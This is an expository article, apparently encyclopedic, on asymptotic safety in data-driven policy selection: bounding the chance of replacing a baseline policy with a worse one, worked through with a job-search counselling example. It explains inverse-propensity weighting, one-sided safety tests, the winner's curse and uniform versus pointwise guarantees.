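# Asymptotic safety in data-driven policy selection: bounding the probability of choosing a policy worse than the baseline

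## Replacing a policy on the evidence of data

Asymptotic safety is a property of certain algorithms that use data to decide whether to replace a policy. A policy is a rule that maps the known facts of a case to an action. It may determine which unemployed people receive counselling, which patients receive a drug, or how an AI system answers a request. Because samples vary by chance, such an algorithm will sometimes replace a policy with a worse one. The algorithm is asymptotically safe if, as the sample grows, the probability of that mistake stays within a limit the user set in advance. Work on the problem comes from econometrics, causal inference and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards), often under the name "safe policy improvement".

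### A job-search service and its options

Suppose a public job-search service currently offers no intensive counselling. Its managers must decide whether to offer it to everyone above a certain age, and where to set the cutoff. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) studied a decision of this form in *CSPI-MT*, using data from a French job-search experiment.

For each client, the service records some characteristics X (here, age), an action A (1 for counselling, 0 for none) and an outcome Y (1 if the client has a job six months later, 0 if not). The baseline policy π₀, which stays in force unless the algorithm selects another, assigns counselling to no one. Each candidate policy π assigns counselling to everyone at or above a different cutoff age, such as 45. The policy value V(π) is the average outcome if the service applied π to the whole population, here the share of all clients who would have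 a job after six months. The policy difference is τ = V(π) − V(π₀), which is negative when the candidate is worse than the baseline.

Suppose that 40% of clients are 45 or over and that counselling would raise their chance of a job from 30% to 35%. The two policies assign the same action to younger clients, so only older clients contribute to τ, which is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the sessions instead reduced the time that older clients spend on applications and lowered their chance to 28%, τ would be −0.008.

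These values are unknown, but they belong to the population and do not change from one sample to the next. As Cho and colleagues point out, the randomness comes from the data and the method of selection. A different sample of clients would give different estimates, and perhaps a different cutoff. The "probability of choosing a worse policy" is therefore a frequency over all the samples the service might have drawn, not the probability that a policy already chosen is worse than the baseline.

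### Valuing a policy that nobody has used

Each client has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with counselling, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The records contain only the outcome under the action the client received. The value of a policy, V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], is an average over potential outcomes, many of them unobserved. Writing outcomes this way also requires that one client's outcome not depend on who else gets counselling. That assumption could fail for a job-search service if counselled clients took vacancies that other clients would have filled.

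Two further conditions allow past records to substitute for the missing outcomes. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among clients with the same recorded characteristics, receiving counselling is unrelated to the potential outcomes. A randomised trial ensures this by design, but ordinary records may not satisfy it. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients to counselling and did not record motivation, the counselled clients would find more jobs even if the sessions were useless. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, describe the assumption as non-testable and often controversial outside experiments.

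The other condition is positivity. The propensity of an action is the probability that a person with given characteristics received it in the data, and positivity requires every propensity to be at least some fixed positive constant. If staff never counselled anyone over 60, the records contain no evidence of what counselling does for them, and more records of the same kind will not help. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) has a section on each condition, the first under the name "exchangeability".

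When both hold, inverse-propensity weighting gives an estimate of the value of any policy. The analyst keeps the clients whose actual action agrees with the policy, divides each of their outcomes by the propensity of that action, and averages over all n clients:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) is the propensity of the action that client i received. Dividing by the propensity gives more weight to clients who received rarer actions. If one young client in five received counselling, each one who did counts as five. The estimate is right on average because a client enters the sum with probability p and has weight 1/p, and the two cancel.

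Suppose the service ran a trial in which clients aged 45 or over had a 50% chance of counselling and younger clients a 20% chance. Five records might look like this.

| Age | Counselled | Propensity of that action | Job after six months | Term for "counsel at 45+" | Term for "counsel nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 33 | yes | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
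| 57 | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 61 | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The 28-year-old went without counselling, as both policies prescribe, so counts towards both. The 33-year-old received counselling, which neither policy prescribes at that age, so counts towards neither. The 57-year-old's treatment matches the baseline and the 61-year-old's matches the candidate, but neither person found a job, so both add zero. The estimated policy difference is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, although no one has run the service with a cutoff at 45.

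Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) note in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that when a candidate policy differs greatly from the one that generated the data, much of the sample receives little weight. The effective sample size is then smaller than the number of records.

### From an estimate to a test

The whole estimated gain of 0.40 comes from one person, the 50-year-old who found a job, so the estimate could be quite different in another sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the five clients, the differences between the last two columns are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.89, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.40, as large as the estimate.

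A lower confidence bound is a number computed from the data that lies above the true value with probability at most γ, the tolerated error rate. The usual recipe subtracts a multiple of the standard error (SE) from the estimate:

L = τ̂ − z · SE

For γ = 5% the multiplier z is 1.645. It comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent terms approximately follows, so the promise about γ is itself approximate and improves with the size of the sample. In the example L = 0.40 − 0.66 = −0.26. (Five clients are far too few for the normal approximation, but the arithmetic is the same for five thousand.)

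The safety test is to adopt the candidate only if L is above zero. If the candidate is worse than the baseline, τ is below zero, so L can be above zero only if it is also above τ, which happens with probability at most γ. Statisticians call the test one-sided because it guards against error in only one direction.

A candidate that fails the test may still be better than the baseline. Suppose the true gain is 0.02 and the standard deviation stays at 0.89. An estimate of exactly 0.02 passes only if the standard error is no more than about 0.012, which requires about 5,400 clients. Even with that many clients, the candidate passes only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it.

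### Choosing among many candidates

All of this holds for a single candidate that the managers chose before seeing the data. In practice they would rather try twenty cutoffs and take the one that looks best. Suppose all twenty are very slightly worse than the baseline, and the estimates of their gains have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01. The highest estimate will then average about 0.019, an apparent gain of nearly two percentage points. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it arises because picking the highest estimate favours candidates whose errors happen to be large and positive.

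The policy with the largest estimated gain can be very likely to do worse than the baseline. Cho and colleagues simulated policies that assign treatment using a cutoff on a score. Treatment lowered the average outcome at every score, so the best policy was to treat nobody. With 2,000 observations, the cutoff with the largest estimated gain was worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time.

A safety test does not solve the problem if it uses the same data as the search. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) give the simplest case in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. With two candidates, each tested at error rate γ, a mistake about either one can cause a bad change, so the overall error rate can reach 2γ. With twenty independent tests at 5%, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is 64%. Neighbouring age cutoffs share most of their clients, so their errors are correlated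 and the true figure would be lower, though still well above 5%.

Data splitting avoids the problem of choosing and testing a candidate on the same records. The analyst divides the records at random, chooses a candidate on one part and tests it on the rest. Because the choice does not depend on the test records, a single test at level γ remains valid. Thomas and colleagues used one-fifth of the data for the search and four-fifths for the test. This makes the standard error in the test about 12% larger than it would be with all the data. The standard errors in the search are more than twice as large, so the search may well choose a poor cutoff that then fails the test.

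Splitting the data works for inverse-propensity weighting but not for every evaluation method. Many analysts use a model to predict the missing potential outcomes, then estimate the policy's value from those predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on such models. They then simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data in which no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. A model can be wrong in the same direction on both halves of the data, and a fresh sample does not correct that error. For randomised data, the paper's gold standard is inverse-propensity weighting on a held-out part.

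Another remedy avoids splitting the data by lowering all the bounds until they hold for every candidate at once. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee et al., 2025) constructs such bounds and selects the policy with the highest bound. Suppose cutoff 45 has an estimated gain of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04, and cutoff 55 has an estimated gain of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01. If the two estimates are independent and γ = 5%, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.645 to about 1.95. The bounds are then −0.03 for cutoff 45 and 0.02 for cutoff 55, so the rule selects 55, although 45 has the higher estimate.

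### Two aims

Whether 55 is the right cutoff depends on what the managers want. If they want the highest expected value, one method is empirical welfare maximisation, which Kitagawa and Tetenov advocate. It selects the policy with the highest estimated value in a given class, here cutoff 45. They judge it by regret, the average shortfall from the best policy in the class. When the propensities are known, its regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n over a broad set of data distributions, and no other rule has a faster guaranteed rate over that set.

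That result does not limit the probability of choosing a worse policy to 5%. With a single candidate only slightly worse than the baseline, empirical welfare maximisation adopts it almost half the time. Its defenders can reasonably reply that little is lost in such cases, and that a rule requiring strong proof will miss many real improvements. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, restates a result by the econometrician Aleksey Tetenov. A 5% one-sided test is the best rule for keeping worst-case regret low only if the planner weights the regret from a wrong adoption about 102 times as heavily as the regret from a missed improvement. At 1% the ratio is about 970.

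Few people would defend such ratios on the outcomes alone. The case for caution must rest on what V(π) leaves out, such as the cost of reorganising a service or a special duty not to make people worse off by intervening. Cho and colleagues have in mind clinical trials, public policy and also digital marketing, where a bad change causes both needless disruption and lost performance.

A single procedure can combine the search for a higher-value policy with a check on its safety. One method compared in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds the empirical welfare maximiser on part of the data, then uses a safety test on the rest to decide whether to replace the baseline.

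The second aim is to keep the algorithm's probability of selecting a policy worse than the baseline at or below γ, whatever the true policy values are.

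## What asymptotic safety requires

Cho and colleagues turn this aim into a formal condition, Definition 3 of their paper. An algorithm receives n records, the tolerated error rate γ, a finite list of candidate policies and the baseline π₀. It returns one policy, written π̂. The algorithm is asymptotically safe if

lim (n → ∞) sup (P ∈ 𝒫) Pr_P[ V(π̂) < V(π₀) ] ≤ γ

Here P is a data-generating distribution, which fully describes how characteristics, actions and potential outcomes vary together in the population. The distribution class 𝒫 is the set of distributions over which the guarantee should hold. Cho and colleagues include every distribution that meets the three conditions from the job-search example: one client's outcome does not depend on another's treatment, there is no unmeasured confounding, and positivity holds.

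As n grows, the algorithm's highest error rate over all distributions in 𝒫 must settle at or below γ.

### The parts of the definition

The event in square brackets is the error of selecting a policy with a lower value than the baseline. Under a given P, each policy has a fixed value, but the selected policy π̂ varies with the sample.

The inequality is strict, so a tie is not an error. When the algorithm keeps the baseline, π̂ and π₀ are the same policy and have equal values. If ties were errors, keeping the baseline would always be an error, and an algorithm whose candidates were all worse than the baseline could not avoid one. Because ties are allowed, an algorithm can be safe without improving on the baseline. Sawarni and colleagues describe the goal of safe policy improvement as finding a policy that improves on the baseline with high probability, which is more than Definition 3 requires.

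The size of the loss does not matter either. A cutoff that results in one fewer job per million clients is as much an error as a cutoff that results in one fewer job per hundred.

"Sup" is short for supremum, the largest error rate over 𝒫 or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that no error rate exceeds. The managers of the job-search service do not know which distribution their clients come from, but a bound on the supremum holds for every distribution in 𝒫. A low error rate under some distributions cannot offset a high one under others, as it could in an average.

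The limit allows the worst error rate to exceed γ in small samples, provided the excess shrinks to zero as n grows. Many papers write "lim sup" over n instead of "lim" to cover error rates that fluctuate without converging.

Most importantly, the supremum is inside the limit, so the worst distribution is determined separately for each sample size. The worst distribution for 1,000 clients may be harmless with 100,000, when a different distribution is worst.

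### Finite-sample, uniform and pointwise safety

Write e(n, P) for the algorithm's error rate with n records from distribution P. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, sets out three versions of an error guarantee for statistical tests. For policy selection they become:

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Finite-sample safety | e(n, P) ≤ γ for every n and every P in 𝒫 |
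| Uniform asymptotic safety | the limit, as n grows, of the supremum of e(n, P) over 𝒫 is at most γ |
| Pointwise asymptotic safety | for each P in 𝒫 separately, the limit of e(n, P) is at most γ |

Each guarantee implies those below it. If the error rate never exceeds γ, neither does its supremum or the limit of that supremum. The error rate under any one distribution is at most the supremum, so a bound on the limit of the supremum also bounds the limit for that distribution.

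The reverse implications do not hold. An algorithm that adopts a candidate at random when it has fewer than 1,000 records, and otherwise applies a valid safety test, has uniform asymptotic safety but not finite-sample safety. An algorithm can also have pointwise safety without uniform safety, as the example below shows for a common algorithm.

Papers do not all define asymptotic safety the same way. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) uses "asymptotically safe" for an algorithm that returns to a default policy when no candidate passes its screen. The corresponding formula has a limit but no supremum, so the guarantee is pointwise.

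Finite-sample safety is the strongest of the three and is available in some problems. But Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* that finite-sample methods require the user to know strong limits on how extreme the data can be, whereas asymptotic methods usually need weaker assumptions. Finite-sample methods also tend to be conservative, which for policy selection means keeping the baseline too often.

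The job-search data show how large the second drawback can be. For a finite-sample comparison, Cho and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average at every n. With γ = 5%, it replaces the multiplier 1.645 with about 2.45. It also replaces the estimated spread of the data with an upper limit on that spread, here 5.6. With 20,000 test records, a cutoff passes only if its estimated gain exceeds 5.6 × 2.45 / √20,000, or about 0.097. Few job-search programmes could be expected to raise employment by that much, almost ten percentage points. In their experiments, the finite-sample method detected no improvement, although at least half the candidate cutoffs were better than the baseline.

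### Why the supremum comes before the limit

Suppose a service has one candidate policy, and its estimate τ̂ of the policy difference has a normal distribution with mean τ and standard error σ/√n. The greedy rule is to adopt the candidate whenever τ̂ is positive. If τ is negative, this rule errs with probability

Φ(√n · τ / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

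Suppose the outcome is weekly hours of work, with σ = 10, and the candidate lowers the average by 0.05 hours, or three minutes. With 10,000 clients, the standard error is 0.1, so the true difference is half a standard error below zero and the greedy rule adopts the candidate 31% of the time. With a million clients, the standard error is 0.01, so the true difference is five standard errors below zero and the greedy rule adopts the candidate in fewer than one in a million samples.

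The greedy rule is still unsafe with the larger sample. When n is a million, a different candidate with τ = −0.005 is half a standard error below zero, and the greedy rule adopts it 31% of the time.

| Clients | Greedy error, τ = −0.5 | Greedy error, τ = −0.05 | Greedy error, τ = −0.005 | Supremum, greedy rule | Supremum, tested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 48% | 49.8% | 50% | 5% |
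| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 31% | 48% | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 31% | 50% | 5% |

For any fixed τ below zero, the greedy error rate falls to zero as the sample grows, so the rule has pointwise safety. The supremum stays at 50% because, whatever the sample size, some candidates are so close to the baseline that the estimate is almost as likely to be positive as negative. (No candidate reaches 50% exactly. At τ = 0 the rule adopts half the time, but a tie is not an error.)

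The 31% entries, which run diagonally down the table, correspond to a sequence of distributions, one for each n, along which the error rate never improves. Kim (2026), in *Testing Sign Agreement*, describes the general pattern, in which a pointwise guarantee can hold even though the error rate exceeds the stated level at every sample size along some sequence of distributions.

The tested rule is to adopt only if τ̂ exceeds z standard errors, with z = 1.645 for γ = 5%. Its error rate for a negative τ is Φ(√n · τ/σ − z). With 10,000 clients and τ = −0.05, the estimate must be more than 2.145 standard errors above its mean for the rule to err, which happens 1.6% of the time. As τ rises towards zero, the error rate rises towards Φ(−1.645) = 5%, so its supremum over negative τ is γ at every sample size.

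The greedy rule does worse with more candidates. Suppose ten candidates have true values just below zero and independent estimates. The service adopts the one with the highest estimate if that estimate is positive. It avoids an error only when all ten estimates are negative, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so it errs about 99.9% of the time. Chugg and colleagues warn of such cases, noting that under a pointwise guarantee, however large n is, there may be a distribution whose error rate is far from the stated level and even close to 1.

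The greedy rule is also pointwise safe without normality and with any finite list of candidates, as long as the estimates are consistent. Consistency means that under each distribution the estimates converge to the true policy differences. Under a fixed distribution P, the candidates worse than the baseline have a smallest shortfall Δ, which is above zero because the list is finite. The greedy rule can adopt a worse candidate only if that candidate's estimate is too high by more than Δ. By consistency, the probability of such an error goes to zero for each candidate, and so does the sum of these probabilities over the finite list. The greedy rule's error rate is at most this sum, so it goes to zero under every P.

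For a finite list of policies, pointwise safety requires only consistent estimates. The greedy rule, which picks the policy with the highest estimate, is therefore pointwise safe for every γ, even γ = 0, although it never uses the γ that the managers chose. It was pointwise safe even in Cho and colleagues' simulation, where it chose a worse policy in over 80% of samples, because the candidates were a finite list of cutoffs and the estimates were consistent. The definition is a meaningful constraint only if it requires safety to hold uniformly.

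### Whether near-ties matter

The greedy rule loses little on near-ties. In the example with one candidate, its average loss is the size of the harm times the probability of adoption, and this product is at most about 0.17 standard errors. With 10,000 clients, that is 0.017 hours, or one minute, of work a week. However, γ limits how often harmful changes are adopted, and the small size of the harm does not make them less frequent.

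Near-ties are also normal in applied work. Which candidates count as close depends on the standard error, and many real programmes have effects of only one or two standard errors. For this reason, Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, prove their results uniformly. A uniform analysis allows some effects to remain on the margin of significance even in large samples, so it approximates real samples whose estimates are small relative to their standard errors. If the analyst instead holds τ fixed and lets n grow, every nonzero effect ends up many standard errors from zero, and the analysis omits the difficult cases.

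Kim writes that the distinction between pointwise and uniform validity is largely technical in many econometric applications, because reasonable assumptions on the distribution class turn pointwise validity into uniform validity. The distinction matters when a procedure's limiting behaviour jumps as the underlying parameter changes. The greedy rule has such a jump. In the limit, it never adopts a candidate with a negative τ, adopts half the time at τ = 0, and always adopts when τ is positive. In any finite sample, its adoption rate rises steeply around zero instead of jumping, so it adopts candidates with τ just below zero close to 50% of the time. The tested rule's limiting behaviour also jumps at τ = 0, but its adoption rate there is γ, so its rates just below zero are at most γ too.

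### From a confidence bound to safety

The tested rule is safe in the example because the estimates are exactly normal. For other estimates, a valid lower confidence bound L on the policy difference τ is enough. A worse policy can pass the safety test only if its bound exceeds τ, so

e(n, P) ≤ Pr_P[ L > τ ]

This inequality holds for every sample size and every distribution, so the algorithm's safety guarantee is of the same kind as the bound's validity guarantee. If the bound exceeds τ with probability at most γ at every n, the algorithm has finite-sample safety. If this is true only in the limit but uniformly over 𝒫, the algorithm has uniform asymptotic safety. If the limit holds only for each distribution separately, the argument gives only pointwise safety.

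Cho and colleagues show that, for a single cutoff, the probability that their bound exceeds the true difference converges to γ uniformly over 𝒫. This holds under conditions on the accuracy of the models they use.

With data splitting, an asymptotic bound requires the approximation to hold uniformly over the candidates as well as over the distributions, because the search may pick a different candidate in every sample.

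If the analyst tests several candidates at once, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes the probability that at least one candidate's bound exceeds that candidate's true value.

### What the limit tells a user with a fixed sample

A manager with 8,000 records wants to know the error rate at n = 8,000, but Definition 3 does not give it. Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, explain that uniformity guarantees, for any margin ε above zero, a sample size N beyond which the error rate is at most γ + ε for every distribution in the class. If γ is 5% and the manager can accept 6%, a single N works for every distribution in 𝒫.

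Under a pointwise guarantee, N may depend on the distribution. In the example with σ = 10, the greedy rule's error rate falls to 5% at about 108,000 clients if τ = −0.05, 10.8 million if τ = −0.005, and more than a billion if τ = −0.0005. The manager can't tell whether a sample is large enough without knowing τ, which is what the data are needed to estimate.

With a uniform guarantee, the required N does not depend on anything unknown about the clients, but the definition does not specify N. For example, an algorithm that used the greedy rule up to a billion records and a valid safety test thereafter would satisfy Definition 3. Even for a more sensible algorithm, asymptotic safety does not guarantee that 8,000 records are enough.

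Sutherland gives a general recipe for converting a test with a uniform guarantee into one with a finite-sample guarantee when the worst error rate is known. Suppose that rate is 6% over all samples of 8,000 or more, and the manager wants 5%. When a candidate passes the safety test, the algorithm adopts it with probability 5/6 and otherwise keeps the baseline. This lowers the worst error rate to 5%, but the algorithm also loses one detection in six. As n grows, the test's unadjusted worst error rate approaches 5%, so the adoption probability can approach 1. Uniform safety is therefore close to finite-sample safety in principle, although the worst error rate over a large class is rarely known in practice.

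Simulation is the usual substitute. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their methods' error rates may exceed γ, the tolerated rate, in small samples when the baseline is the best policy, and they tested that case. The error rates stayed below γ for values of γ between 1% and 20%. They ran 500 simulations at each setting, so an error rate of 5% would be uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The result is reassuring, but it concerns one distribution, with normal noise and an average treatment effect that is the same at every score. The supremum in Definition 3 is over all of 𝒫, which no finite set of simulations can cover.

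Romano and Shaikh note that if the class 𝒫 is rich enough, there may be no useful procedure with a uniform guarantee over it.

### Detection and expected improvement

An algorithm that always keeps the baseline never selects a worse policy, so it has finite-sample safety over every distribution class and for every γ, but it also never improves on the baseline.

An algorithm that sometimes replaces the baseline can also be safe without learning anything. Suppose it ignores the records and adopts a candidate at random 5% of the time. Its error rate is at most 5% at every sample size and under every distribution, so it has finite-sample safety with γ = 5%. It adopts the candidate just as often when the candidate is disastrous, so safety does not limit the average loss.

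Judging a safe algorithm therefore requires other measures. One is the detection rate, or how often the algorithm returns something other than the baseline. When better candidates exist, a useful algorithm should have a detection rate well above γ, since adopting a candidate at random with probability γ already achieves that rate. Another is the expected improvement, which Cho and colleagues define as the average of V(π̂) − V(π₀) over repeated samples. Keeping the baseline contributes zero to this average.

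The single-candidate example, with 10,000 clients and a standard error of 0.1, shows what the safety test costs and what it prevents:

| True difference τ (hours) | Greedy rule adopts | Tested rule adopts | Expected improvement, greedy | Expected improvement, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 31% | 1.6% | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 13% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| 0.20 | 98% | 64% | 0.195 | 0.128 |
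| 0.50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When τ is negative, every detection is an error. When the true gain is 0.05 hours, the tested rule loses more than four-fifths of the improvement the greedy rule would have achieved. When the gain is 0.50 hours, it loses almost none. Much of the research on safe policy improvement is about how to raise the detection rate for modest gains, like those in the middle rows, while keeping the worst error rate at γ.

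A low detection rate also affects how much to trust a change that has passed the test. According to *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), an error guarantee specifies the sample sizes, the class of distributions, and any conditioning, meaning whatever the probability takes as given. Definition 3 does not condition on the baseline having been replaced, so its error rate is a share of all samples, including those in which the algorithm kept the baseline.

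Suppose 100 services each test one candidate at γ = 5%. Ninety of the candidates are just below zero, and ten have a true gain of 0.20 hours. On average the tests pass 4.5 of the bad candidates and 6.4 of the good ones, so about 41% of the services that change policy make things worse. If the good candidates gained only 0.05 hours, the tests would pass 1.3 of them, and the share would be 78%. Every service has kept its own error rate within 5%. (The guarantee is also for a single decision. A service that tests a new candidate every year takes the risk again each time.)

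### Calibration error

Cho and colleagues add a further criterion, the calibration error. For an algorithm with n records from distribution P it is

| e(n, P) − γ |

the distance between the actual error rate and the tolerated one. Unlike asymptotic safety, it describes performance at a particular sample size and under a particular distribution.

An algorithm that meets a safety requirement should not be expected to have zero calibration error everywhere. If every candidate is better than the baseline, the algorithm cannot select a worse policy, so its error rate is 0 and its calibration error is γ. The errors are the same when the candidates are so bad that any sensible test would reject them.

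Between these extremes, the calibration error depends on how close the candidates are to the baseline. In the example, the tested rule has an error rate of almost exactly 5% for a candidate with τ just below zero, so it has almost no calibration error there. At τ = −0.05, its error rate is 1.6% and its calibration error is 3.4 percentage points. The confidence bound still exceeds τ in 5% of samples, as intended, but in about two-thirds of those samples the bound is below zero, so the service keeps its baseline.

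When γ = 5%, calibration error is the same for an error rate of 2% as for one of 8%, though only the higher rate breaks the safety requirement. The lower rate can mean that the bounds are wider than necessary, which reduces the detection rate. It can also mean that the candidates were plainly bad, in which case the low rate is not a problem. Random adoption has a calibration error of zero whenever all the candidates are worse than the baseline.

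Calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the detection rate. In the simulation where no policy could beat the baseline, Cho and colleagues found similar calibration errors for their methods and the finite-sample method. In the experiments where better cutoffs existed, their methods found them regularly, while the finite-sample method found none.

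## Which distributions the guarantee can cover

A larger distribution class 𝒫 makes asymptotic safety a stronger claim, because the worst error rate is then a maximum over more distributions. If the class is too large, an algorithm can be asymptotically safe only by almost never choosing a policy other than the baseline.

### Losses too rare to appear in the data

Suppose the job-search service measures each client's outcome as a net benefit in thousands of euros, after any compensation the service pays. The candidate policy is to counsel everyone. Under a distribution Q, this policy raises the average outcome by 0.1, or €100 per client.

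For each sample size n, this good candidate becomes a bad one under a second distribution Pₙ. Counselling works as it does under Q, except that with probability 1/(10n) it leads to a loss of 2n. With 10,000 clients in the sample, one client in 100,000 costs the service €20 million. The losses lower the average by 2n × 1/(10n) = 0.2 for every n, so the policy difference τ falls from 0.1 to about −0.1.

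A sample of n clients contains no such loss with probability (1 − 1/(10n))ⁿ, which is about 90%. (It is higher if some clients in the data went without counselling.) Samples without a loss follow the same distribution as samples from Q, so any rule treats them in the same way:

Pr under Pₙ [adopt] ≥ 0.90 × Pr under Q [adopt]

A rule that adopts the good candidate 80% of the time therefore adopts the bad one at least 72% of the time. More data does not help, because the class contains another distribution with losses that are rarer and larger, which causes the same problem at the larger sample size.

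The 90% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100%. If a loss has probability 1/(1,000n) and size 200n, the expected loss is still 0.2, but 99.9% of samples contain no loss. So at every sample size, the probability of adopting the good candidate under Q is at most the supremum of the error rate over 𝒫. An algorithm that is asymptotically safe over such a class adopts a better candidate with a limiting probability of at most γ, which is no better than adopting at random.

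Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved an impossibility result of this kind in 1956, which Sutherland restates for tests of whether a mean is zero. If a test has a uniform asymptotic guarantee over all distributions with finite variance, its limiting probability of detecting a nonzero mean is no higher than its tolerated error rate, however far the mean is from zero.

Data alone cannot rule out even a far-fetched loss, such as €20 million from job counselling. If 10,000 records contain no catastrophe, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at that frequency, about 5% of samples of that size would contain none). The records also contain no information about how bad a catastrophe would be, so any limit on the damage must come from outside the data.

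### A fixed limit on outcomes

Some outcomes are bounded by definition. If the outcome is 1 for a job and 0 for no job, counselling can change it by at most 1 for any client. A loss that occurs with probability 1/(10n) then lowers the average by at most about 1/(10n), far too little to cancel a gain of 0.1.

The service would have to harm many more people for the candidate to be worse than the baseline. If counselling left a share p of clients without a job they would otherwise have had, and the rest still gained 0.1 on average, the policy difference would be 0.1 × (1 − p) − p. This is negative only if p is above 9.1%. The probability that a sample of 100 counselled clients includes none of the people harmed would then be below 1 in 10,000. The bad distribution now produces data different enough for a test to detect.

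If outcomes and inverse-propensity weights have known limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives finite-sample safety for every distribution within those limits, but with the low detection rate that Cho and colleagues found. Weekly hours of work have a natural limit of 168, but few people come near it, so a bound based on it would be very wide. For medical costs or company revenue, any limit is the analyst's judgement.

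### Moment conditions for the t-test

The usual safety test is a one-sided t-test with an estimated standard error, and it doesn't require a known bound on the outcomes. Sutherland notes that for distributions with finite variance, the t-test has a pointwise guarantee and eventually detects any nonzero mean. Bahadur and Savage's result implies that it cannot also have a uniform guarantee over all these distributions.

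In the example with losses of 2n, the variance is finite for each n but grows in proportion to n. Requiring every variance in the class to be below a common limit would prevent this growth. That would be enough for a cautious finite-sample rule if the analyst knew the limit, but not for the t-test.

To see why, suppose the analyst could observe the gain or loss D from the candidate for each of 10,000 clients. D is normal with mean 0.019 and standard deviation 1, except that with probability 1 in 100,000 it equals −2,000. The rare losses lower the mean by 0.02, so τ is −0.001 and the candidate is worse than the baseline. The variance is about 41, and the rare losses contribute 40 of that.

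About 90% of samples contain none of the rare losses. In those samples the estimated standard error is about 0.01, and the candidate passes if its estimated gain exceeds 0.0165, which happens 60% of the time. The overall error rate is therefore at least 54%. The same example works at every sample size n if the mean outside the rare losses is 1.9/√n and the losses have size 20√n and probability 1/(10n). The variance then stays at about 41, and the error rate stays at or above 54%.

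The t-test fails here because nearly all of the variance comes from an event that most samples do not contain. Romano and Shaikh exclude such cases by imposing what they call "a very weak uniform integrability condition". For the t-test, the condition concerns the standardised difference Z = (D − τ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of D. The share of the variance that comes from values of Z beyond a cutoff λ is

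E[ Z² · 1{|Z| > λ} ]

For any single distribution with finite variance, this share goes to zero as λ grows. Uniform integrability requires the share's largest value over the class to go to zero too. In the example, the rare losses lie about 3√n standard deviations from the mean, so for any fixed λ there is a sample size at which 98% of the variance lies beyond λ.

A simpler sufficient condition is that some moment above the second has the same upper limit for every distribution in the class. If E|Z|³ is always at most 10, the share of variance beyond λ is at most 10/λ, or 1% when λ is 1,000. Bounded outcomes satisfy such a limit only if σ cannot be too small, because calculating Z involves dividing by σ. The usual requirements are therefore an upper limit on a moment of D and a lower limit on the variance of D. The analyst can run the t-test without knowing either limit, but the sample size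 at which the test's error rate comes close to γ depends on both.

### How slowly the error rate can approach γ

The Berry–Esseen theorem gives an explicit version of this dependence. Let ρ = E|Z|³ be the standardised third absolute moment. For an average of n independent terms with known standard deviation, the theorem limits the error of the normal approximation at every x:

| Pr[ √n(τ̂ − τ)/σ ≤ x ] − Φ(x) | ≤ 0.48 · ρ / √n

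The constant is the same for every distribution, so the limit is uniform over any class in which ρ has a common maximum. (With an estimated standard deviation, the constants in known versions are larger.)

If ρ is 10 and n is 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.048. A test designed for γ = 5% is then guaranteed to have an error rate only below 9.8%. The analyst would need about 230,000 records to guarantee an error rate below 6%.

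A third moment of 10 is not extreme, since an outcome that happens to one person in a hundred, such as a serious side effect, has a ρ of about 9.9. The actual error for such an outcome is much smaller than the theorem allows. With 10,000 records and a known standard deviation, the usual lower confidence bound on its frequency is too high in about 5.2% of samples. The theorem allows for more error because it has to cover every distribution with the same third moment, including less well-behaved ones. A manager with 10,000 records can therefore use either a guarantee of 9.8% for the whole class or a figure near 5% for distributions similar to those already checked.

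### The class in Cho and colleagues' theorem

Cho and colleagues state in a footnote that they place no restrictions on outcomes beyond the three conditions that define 𝒫 (no effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome, no unmeasured confounding, and positivity).

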